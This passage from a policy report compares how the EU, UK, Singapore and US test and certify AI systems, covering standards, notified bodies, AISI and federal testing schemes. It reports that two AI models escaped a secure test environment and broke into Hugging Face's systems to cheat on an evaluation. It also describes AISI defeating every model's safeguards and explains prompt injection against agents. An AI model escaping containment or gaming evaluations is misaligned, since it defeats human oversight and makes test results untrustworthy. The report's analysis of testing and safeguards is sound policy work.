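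The count of nine may be too high, because it includes Denmark on the basis of a Danish law that took effect in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had national contact points for only eight countries in March 2026. Three of the eight were still awaiting final approval, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

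These authorities will be able to obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. Anyone can complain to them, including a rejected job applicant who suspects that an AI tool was unfair. But applicants have nowhere to complain if their country has no authority, and they won't think to complain if they don't know that the employer used AI.

The number of notified bodies designated under the Act is harder to establish. Delays in appointing the authorities that designate them have kept the number down. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were behind in appointing those responsible for assessors of AI medical devices.

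The Omnibus temporarily allows notified bodies that already assess medical devices, lifts or other regulated products to assess the AI in them too, provided that their existing designation included a check of certain requirements on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, the temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for these products begin in August 2028. Manufacturers could get an early assessment during that period, but authorities will have to process the notified bodies' applications quickly to avoid a shortage of assessors when the duties begin.

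A notified body's designation will also specify the kinds of AI it is competent to assess, with separate codes for systems that process images, generative AI, and newer technologies such as agents. A body that has spent decades examining X-ray machines will also need to show that it understands the software. This requirement is a sensible precaution after the PIP breast implant scandal.

Developers can get some practical help before an assessment. The EU co-funds four networks of testing and experimentation facilities, which cover healthcare, manufacturing, farming and food, and cities. A company can test a nearly finished product there, such as a farm robot, in realistic conditions. The facilities help the company find faults but do not certify that the product meets the Act. Each member state must also have a "regulatory sandbox" running by 2 August 2027, in which companies develop and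 test new systems under an authority's supervision.

### What providers measure themselves against

Until more standards are published, a provider preparing for the Act can use EN 18286 for its quality-management system, but has only unfinished drafts and its own judgement for other subjects. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, an article in the American law and policy forum Just Security, argues that companies are therefore writing the standards for their own products.

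The paper describes a gradual process. A provider has to show that its system is accurate enough and that people can oversee it. Since no published standard defines "enough", the provider chooses a measure and a threshold, and explains them in its documentation. If someone is later harmed, regulators and courts have little to judge the system against except that documentation. The provider's choices then begin to define what the law requires, and other companies copy them.

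Some choices involve conflicts between the Act's requirements. The Act requires both accuracy and human oversight, but the article gives the example of a system that is the most accurate available and too complex for a person to oversee effectively. Without a standard, the company that wants to sell the system decides how to trade one off against the other.

Its main example of the danger is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax administration used an algorithm to select benefit claims for checks and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, disproportionately affecting parents from immigrant backgrounds. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined an adequate human review, so the administration had no outside benchmark it was forced to meet before the harm built up.

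A standard might have exposed the problem earlier, but the lack of one was not the only cause. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the tax administration had broken existing privacy law. An agency that ignores a legal duty may ignore a standard too, unless someone checks its work.

Just Security also notes that relying on their own benchmarks is risky for providers, since a court could reject those benchmarks. It proposes judging a rule by whether a regulator can use it to measure a company against something other than the company's own choices. EN 18286 passes this test on matters such as record-keeping, but not on error rates. Companies may therefore keep setting the most important thresholds even after the committee finishes its work, unless the later standards contain pass marks.

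Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator breaks the rule if it can foreseeably and repeatably produce such images and lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A company could make 3,000 independent attempts to defeat its safeguards, see none succeed, and claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The law does not specify whether that would be sufficient.

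### The separate route for general-purpose models

General-purpose models have their own rules, which require neither CE marking nor a notified body. Since August 2025, developers have had to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

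A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter comes closest to requiring third-party assessment. Besides running their own tests, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

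This improves on leaving outside evaluation entirely to a developer's goodwill. Its weakness is that no accreditation scheme recognises evaluators of frontier models, so the developer is the first to judge who is "qualified". The developer also sets its own limits for acceptable risk.

The code also covers checks within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. This internal assurance is a first-party assessment, which can catch mistakes if the reviewers are free to contradict the team that built the model, but doesn't replace an outside check.

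A developer can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not bring a presumption of conformity, as Marcelin points out.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the office can demand documents, evaluate a model, obtain access to it, order corrections and have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a complaints procedure for companies that build products on other developers' models.

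The Omnibus extended the AI Office's role to many finished products. If a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the office usually supervises the system as well as the model. The office would supervise a recruitment tool that OpenAI built on its own model, but a national authority would supervise one that a small firm built on OpenAI's model. For the systems it supervises, the office can inspect premises, copy records, question staff and order a recall.

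Under these powers, general chatbots have a European regulator but few specific tests to pass. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its provider must therefore assess risks, including those to public health, and pay for an independent audit each year. Auditors could examine how the company handles bad medical advice, but the law sets no acceptable rate of wrong answers.

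The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and the *New York Times* put its AI safety unit at about 40 in September. These staff may have to check several new frontier models a month, each from a company with far more people and computing power.

An incident in July 2026 also revealed a gap in the law. According to Stan, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the AI Office could act. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

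The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what safety practices they have changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, supported by members of the European Parliament and AI researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example by checking how much computing power a company has used. They also want it to move on to evaluations, fines and market withdrawal if the answers are unsatisfactory.

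Verification would address the main weakness of the current system, but it would need many more specialists. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but does not give a number. The office may appoint outside experts and auditors to help supervise AI systems, which would be quicker than recruiting staff. It would then need rules on conflicts of interest, because many of the available experts also work for the developers.

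### The five questions applied to the EU

| Question | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed test? | Only for some products and properties | No, developers mostly choose their own |
| Is there a standard with pass criteria? | No, EN 18286 covers company processes | No, and the Commission has not requested a standard |
| Are there competent assessors with access? | Partly, for regulated products; most listed uses need no outside assessor | Partly; the AI Office can demand access but has few staff, and nobody accredits outside evaluators |
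| Is there a legal duty or strong incentive? | Yes, but only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Does anyone monitor and correct products after sale? | Medical devices already have this; for many other systems the authorities are incomplete | Yes in law, though the AI Office has little experience of using its powers |

The EU leads on legal duties but is furthest behind on tests and pass marks. American hair dryer safety developed in the opposite order, with a widely followed standard first and a federal rule later. The EU's approach protects people sooner if the standards are ready, because no company can opt out. If they aren't, companies will have to sign declarations of conformity in December 2027 using thresholds they chose themselves.

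The draft standard on bias will give an early indication of which is more likely. If it sets limits, or at least a common way to measure differences between groups, a national authority could compare the recruitment firm's figures with its competitors'. If it only requires the firm to have a procedure for managing bias, the authority can confirm that the procedure exists but will have no agreed basis for deciding whether the tool is fair enough to sell.

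## The United Kingdom and Singapore: building a voluntary assurance market

Neither the United Kingdom nor Singapore has a general law that requires companies to have their AI assessed. Both governments are first trying to increase the supply of assessors and test methods, and they expect companies to pay for assessments because customers want proof. Older laws still cover particular uses. For example, both countries regulate X-ray software as a medical device, and a British employer that ranks applicants with AI must comply with equality and data protection law. Neither country requires a test of a general chatbot's medical advice.

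The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because standards and assessors weren't ready. A country that trains assessors before it needs them is less likely to face this delay. But assessors also need clients, and in older industries companies usually sought assessment because of a law, a retailer or an insurer.

### Four barriers in the British market

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes four problems that hold back independent assessors:

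- Customers cannot easily judge the quality of an assessment. Several certificates in AI assurance skills existed when the roadmap came out, but none came from an organisation with UKAS accreditation.
- Skilled people are scarce. An AI auditor may need to understand machine learning, law, company governance and the client's industry. The Alan Turing Institute, which researched this with the government, found that firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.
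- Clients withhold information. Some worry about trade secrets, and others have never kept the records an assessor needs. A client that doesn't know what an assessor requires may also hand over too much and create a security risk.
- Test methods have to keep up with the technology, but assessors seldom see how developers build their systems. The roadmap calls the market incentives to invest in new methods weak.

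These problems make one another worse. A hospital that cannot tell a good assessor from a bad one has little reason to pay more for the good one, or to share its patients' data with either.

### The market figures

The roadmap counts 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. They employed about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus the goods and services they bought in) in 2024. Only a minority of them are independent assessors. The roadmap describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market and cites an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms from the government's first study of the sector in November 2024.

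The government projects that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to the adoption of AI. The roadmap gives no growth assumptions or range of uncertainty for this figure, but the growth it implies is easy to calculate:

(18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 0.30

To reach £18.8 billion, the market would have to grow by about 30% a year for 11 years. The government's November 2024 study had projected roughly £6.5 billion by the same date, which would require growth of about 18% a year. Both projections are still in use. BCS, the professional body for computing, gives the £18.8 billion figure in its announcement of the government's assurance consortium, but also quotes a director of the trade association techUK who expects "six-fold" growth, which matches the older projection.

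A projection that nearly triples in under a year is a weak basis for planning how many auditors to train. The projection also depends on how much companies adopt AI, so it isn't independent evidence that they will pay someone to check their AI.

### Why Britain began with people

The roadmap considers three ways to show customers that an assessor is any good:

| Model | What a certificate or accreditation would vouch for | Main difficulty |
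|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | One person's skills and qualifications | Few suitable courses, and no agreement on what the profession covers |
| Process certification | A method, such as the way a firm carries out bias audits | Slow and expensive, and could suggest agreement on methods where there is none |
| Accreditation | A firm's competence and impartiality | Few standards to accredit firms against |

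Officials chose to begin with the first because they thought the market too immature for the other two, although UKAS had already begun accrediting firms that certify AI management systems. They based their warning about process certification on experience in computer security, where certification under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. AI assessors also tailor their work to each client and often change their methods, and a fixed certificate would make both harder.

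Professional certification avoids much of this because a person can be competent before anyone has settled on a single test. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets competence standards for people who work in computer security. The roadmap suggests starting with AI auditors, whose work is more established than other work in the field.

The weakness of this choice is that a qualified auditor still needs a standard to audit against, as laboratories have for hair dryers. Without one, two certified British auditors could carefully examine the same recruitment tool and disagree about whether it is fair enough to use. Qualifications do not guarantee independence either. Enron's auditors were professional accountants, but they were not independent enough of the company.

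The roadmap did not cover certification of AI products themselves. Some firms already offer product tests. BSI, for example, examines a client's algorithms, models and data sets, and measures bias using an international document, ISO/IEC 24027. But no British scheme yet gives such a test the standing of a UL mark.

### What the roadmap has produced so far

The consortium that is meant to build the profession started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads it, and the other founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society. Its term is one year at first, and it has three tasks:

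1. Write a voluntary code of ethics for people who work in AI assurance.
2. Describe the skills that different assurance jobs require.
3. Map the information that assessors need from their clients for each type of assessment.

The third could be the most useful, because a recruitment firm might be more willing to open its records if it knew that every auditor would ask for the same list, and its customers would more easily notice a refusal. But several consortium members sell qualifications, certificates or accreditation, so they could benefit if the profession required them. BCS had already called for registration of AI assurance professionals.

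All three tasks were still under way when the trade association techUK held an anniversary event on 28 September 2026. The programme for *One year on* (2026) included sessions to test an "emerging" skills framework against practitioners' experience and to discuss a credible path to certification. Britain had not yet certified any auditors under the plan, although a code of ethics and a list of skills shouldn't take as long to produce as a European standard.

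The other main commitment was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new testing tools and methods. According to the roadmap, the fund's first round would open for applications in spring 2026. In September, techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

Most of the visible progress is at NPL, the national measurement institute, which maintains Britain's standards for quantities such as time and mass. The government announced in January 2026 that NPL would run a new Centre for AI Measurement. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) puts the investment at £10.5 million and describes the centre as a central pillar of the innovation fund. If that money comes out of the fund's £11 million, about £500,000 would remain for everyone else.

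According to a notice on the government's contracts website, the centre's contract is estimated to run from April 2026 to March 2030. The centre will help create testing tools, research performance measures for highly capable AI, and help companies check that their own assurance products work (Find a Tender, 2026). This is the part of the British plan that could produce a test two laboratories can repeat. Four years is realistic for measurement research, though AI models may have changed a great deal by then.

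### Will companies pay for assessments without a legal duty?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's July 2025 report *Going Pro?* examined the case for an assurance profession. When the consortium launched, the institute's Lara Groves said its research had found that a professional assurance sector would help developers and deployers show that their systems are trustworthy and reliable, and help assurance serve the public interest. This supports the British plan to increase the supply of assurance, but it doesn't show how many companies will want an assessment, particularly one that might go badly.

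The trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that investors ask for assurance evidence before investing, that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and that buyers are beginning to write AI governance into contracts. techUK gives no figures for how common these practices are, and its members include companies that sell assurance. Still, this pressure could plausibly lead AI companies to seek assurance, since similar pressure works on makers of electrical goods.

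A voluntary assurance market probably works best where buyers themselves suffer when a product fails, and worst where the product mostly affects other people, because demand for testing is likely to be weaker there. A hospital that buys X-ray software wants it to find tumours, so it has good reason to pay for an independent test. An employer that buys a ranking tool mainly wants to fill jobs quickly, and the people the tool wrongly rejects are not the tool's customers. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a headache has no contract to negotiate.

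Few New York employers published a bias audit of their hiring tools, even though a law required one for some tools. That is discouraging for a voluntary market in Britain, where employers have less reason to commission an audit because no equivalent law requires it. British assessors won't get many clients from this industry through EU rules either, since a recruitment firm selling into the EU will be allowed to assess its own tool.

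A government can create demand for assurance by requiring it from its own suppliers, without imposing a general duty. Since 2014, Britain has required suppliers for certain central government contracts to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic computer security. A similar condition for AI would cover suppliers to hospitals, schools and welfare offices, where many high-stakes systems operate. The government would need a credible assessment to require, so it would have to wait for the consortium's work or specify a test itself.

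### The AI Security Institute

Britain relies on a government body rather than a market to test frontier models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), created in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests whether the most capable models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and how easily users can get around their safeguards. In December 2025 it reported that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to defeat the biological safeguards rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

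AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Developers have taken the institute seriously. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, AISI was the only tester outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos when the company judged the model too dangerous to release. Within a week, AISI published an evaluation warning that the model could hack into critical infrastructure previously thought secure.

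AISI's access depends on the developers' consent, and in September 2026 it turned out to depend on the American government's too. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before the companies shared them with AISI. An American official said the government wanted to be sure its own systems were secure first. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that access was at first limited to American organisations.

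The restriction was brief. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of a *Telegraph* report that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. Britain regained access through diplomacy and never had a legal right to it.

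Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since asked the government to fix this. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or get its way if it disagrees with a company about safety. The ten gaps the committee lists in British policy include the lack of compulsory incident reports, a power to halt deployment and defined limits for acceptable risk.

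On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), went further than the government by calling for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She likened this to safety checks on aircraft and drugs. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she contrasted AISI's budget of £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. The ratio of 25,000 to one exaggerates the mismatch because much of that spending goes on chips and data centres, but AISI is still small compared with any of the companies it tests.

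The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement the following day. He argued that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to restrain them and Britain might lose access to their products. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law. Britain instead hopes to agree common safeguards through its 2027 G20 presidency.

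Reynolds has a point about market size, since a company that accepts a test as a condition of selling to the whole EU might not do so for Britain alone. But his argument is weaker after September, when Britain lost early access to a model without having passed any such law. His objection also applies only to frontier developers, so it gives no reason to leave a British recruitment firm's ranking tool untested.

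The government may want more power than Reynolds's answer suggests. In October, Elle Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a discretionary power would be compatible with Reynolds's position because it would not require every developer to submit every model. The Cabinet Office has also said it will consider using the bill to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported.

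Access to closed models covers only part of the risk, because anyone can download the weights of open models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI can test an open model as soon as it is public, but by then nobody can recall it. Because open models lag behind closed ones, AISI's tests of closed models give Britain a few months' warning of what anyone may soon be able to download.

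Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws against child labour had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has inspectors but no law for them to enforce.

### Singapore's pilot with 17 companies and public bodies

Singapore has concentrated on finished applications. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that a government agency set up to develop AI testing tools, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that were deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the British roadmap, the pilot aimed to turn emerging practice in technical testing into shared norms.

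The applications were real and included a Changi General Hospital tool that summarises medical reports and a health information assistant from Synapxe, which runs technology for Singapore's public health system. Each pair decided which risks mattered for its application and then designed tests for them. For example, a wrong summary could affect a patient's follow-up care, and an assistant open to the public also has to handle people who try to make it misbehave.

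The foundation's report on the pilot, published in May 2025, gave four main pieces of advice:

1. Decide which risks matter in the application's own setting before choosing a test. A general benchmark may measure something irrelevant.
2. Expect to create test data. None of the participants could simply pick up a suitable data set, so people and AI models had to write realistic questions, rare cases and attacks.
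3. Test the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. If a chatbot looks up a document and then writes a reply, a tester who sees only the reply may not know which step went wrong.
4. Use language models to grade answers, but check them against human graders.

The last point is easy to underestimate. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers 2% of the time. A language model grades it, catches 80% of the wrong answers, and wrongly marks 3% of the correct ones as errors. The error rate it reports will be:

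0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.045

The grader makes the chatbot look more than twice as bad as it is, because most of the "errors" it finds are correct answers. If human experts grade a sample of the same answers, testers can estimate the grader's two rates and correct the result:

(0.045 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 0.02

The same chatbot would get a different uncorrected score from a different grader. A standard for such tests would therefore have to require testers to compare their grader with human graders, or at least to publish its error rates.

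### Singapore's sandbox and testing guidance

In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It still matches deployers with testers, but now also covers AI agents and risks such as leaks of confidential data and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the AI reads. Testing for prompt injection matters more for an agent that can send emails or make payments than for a chatbot, because a hidden instruction could make the agent take those actions. Taking part is voluntary and does not exempt anyone from existing law.

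Singapore's government also published a draft "starter kit" for testing applications built on language models in May 2025. It covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Companies could run the suggested tests with Project Moonshot, a free toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation. This lowers the cost of a first test for small companies that cannot afford a specialist.

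Singapore's pilot produced practical lessons within about four months, while the European committee spent 29 months on a draft about company processes. The pilot had a much easier task, since it did not have to produce a text with legal force or settle what counts as passing. Its participants also volunteered to be tested, so we can learn little from it about companies that would rather not know what a test would find.

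The pilot also did not show that its tests were repeatable, because each pair worked on its own application with its own method. The sandbox could check this cheaply by giving two testing firms the same application and having them test it independently. If their error rates differed widely, Singapore would know which parts of its guidance needed more detail. Its government testers have already done something similar for models in the joint exercises with other countries.

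### The five questions in Britain and Singapore

| Question | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed test? | Not for most AI; NPL's centre has begun work on measurement | Partly; shared guidance and free tools cover common risks, but testers still design many tests themselves |
| Is there a standard with pass criteria? | No general one | No general one |
| Are there competent assessors with access? | Partly; AISI is expert but has no right of access, and the profession for commercial auditors is unfinished | Partly; specialist firms have tested real applications, with the deployers' consent |
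| Is there a legal duty or strong incentive? | Only for some products, such as medical devices; elsewhere it depends on customers, investors and insurers | Only for some products; elsewhere the government offers help with testing |
| Does anyone monitor and correct products after sale? | Existing regulators do for some products; wider reporting of AI incidents is under discussion | Existing regulators do for some products, without a general system for AI |

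Britain is stronger at testing frontier models, while Singapore has more to offer a company that wants to test a chatbot soon. Neither has set a pass mark that would let customers compare companies' results. Singapore could develop one for a single use, such as summarising medical reports, from tests its hospitals and testing firms have already run. Britain's measurement institute could check whether two laboratories would get the same result.

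## The United States: voluntary federal tests and state disclosure laws

Many of the leading AI developers are American, so the United States could require tests that Britain probably can't, but Congress has not done so. Since June 2026 the federal government has invited developers to share their most capable models before release, and California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither requires a model to pass a test. AI built for some uses has separate rules, such as the FDA's rules for medical devices.

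### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Donald Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, which sets out this process for frontier models:

1. The Treasury, the defence department and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", such as hacking.
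2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, consults other officials and determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
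5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with partners such as infrastructure companies, which may happen well before the model's public release.

A model is covered if it scores high on a benchmark of hacking ability. Coverage only makes the model eligible for early review and doesn't mean it failed a test. The order doesn't specify what happens if officials find something alarming, and it rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or clearance. The government can neither require the test nor refuse the product, so the order lacks both parts of approval regulation as Carpenter defines it. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus would not be covered,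 because the benchmark doesn't measure other dangers.

A draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is long enough to find some faults, as SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra showed, but it may be too short even for the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues propose.

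The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

The scheme may be less voluntary than it looks. TechTarget questions whether companies that work for federal agencies, or are bidding to, will be free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers faced similar pressure in September, when the White House asked them to delay British testing. Such pressure can get a developer to cooperate, but it doesn't establish in advance what the developer has to show.

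### The unpublished framework

Officials had until August 1 to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that they met the deadline, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

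The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House did not release it either (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the companies whose models the government wants to test, had reviewed a draft, but outside researchers cannot read the framework.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, there were no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the lack of public criteria as one of its two main complaints about the order, because partners get early access to some of the world's most capable models.

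### Who should set the threshold

The federation's other complaint is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. It proposes two changes:

- The defence department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.
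- NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each partner does, after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency.

Having one body both write a standard and apply it isn't unusual. The FDA decides what evidence it wants and then judges each drug, but it publishes most of its guidance, which companies and doctors can criticise. For hair dryers, separate bodies write the standard and apply it.

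The research centres would be an improvement because they already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the defence department, which includes the NSA. They might notice a badly designed test quickly but be slower to say publicly that the NSA had set the wrong threshold.

The order gives no reason for keeping the benchmark secret, beyond describing advanced AI as a matter of national security. One likely reason is that published questions could end up in a model's training data and spoil the test. Publishing a realistic hacking test might also reveal unpatched software flaws or methods that the NSA uses itself, and foreign governments could use a public threshold to identify which models are worth stealing.

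These reasons justify hiding the questions and perhaps the threshold, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the procedure. NIST keeps only some of the material in its face recognition tests secret. The government could similarly disclose how many trials it runs, whether it tests models with their safeguards on or off, and which updates require a new test, without helping anyone hack a computer.

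### The Commerce Department's testing centre

A second group of federal testers works at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), within NIST. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently. Its current name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence."

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so it covers dangers that the NSA's benchmark leaves out. It also assesses foreign models, including checking them for hidden "backdoors".

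For its standards work, the centre writes guidelines with other parts of NIST and helps industry develop voluntary standards. This work could eventually matter more than any single test, because NIST has decades of experience in making measurements comparable and has already judged AI testing methods ready for standards. But the centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it may find it awkward to publish a result that would help a foreign regulator make its case.

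The centre gets access to models by agreement. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) dates these agreements to May 5, 2026, and explains that officials can test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model could do if someone bypassed them.

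Since then the public has learned little about the results. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. However, the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so the restriction may apply mainly to American models, which are the ones most Americans use.

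The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST now fills in. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

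In the same story, two anonymous former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

Some evidence supports the second view. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Better coordination would be useful, since the NSA, the centre and several departments now share the work. But an informal reporting line leaves no public record of who changed a finding, and the centre makes this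 worse by not publishing its methods and results. If it did, outsiders could at least notice when a conclusion didn't follow from the evidence.

The White House has also set up a task force on AI policy. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. The task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. In the meantime, the administration relies on a voluntary safety pact from September, in which Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing". According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will check that companies keep to the pact.

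### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns "catastrophic" risks, meaning those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

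| What SB 53 requires | What the state can check |
|---|---|
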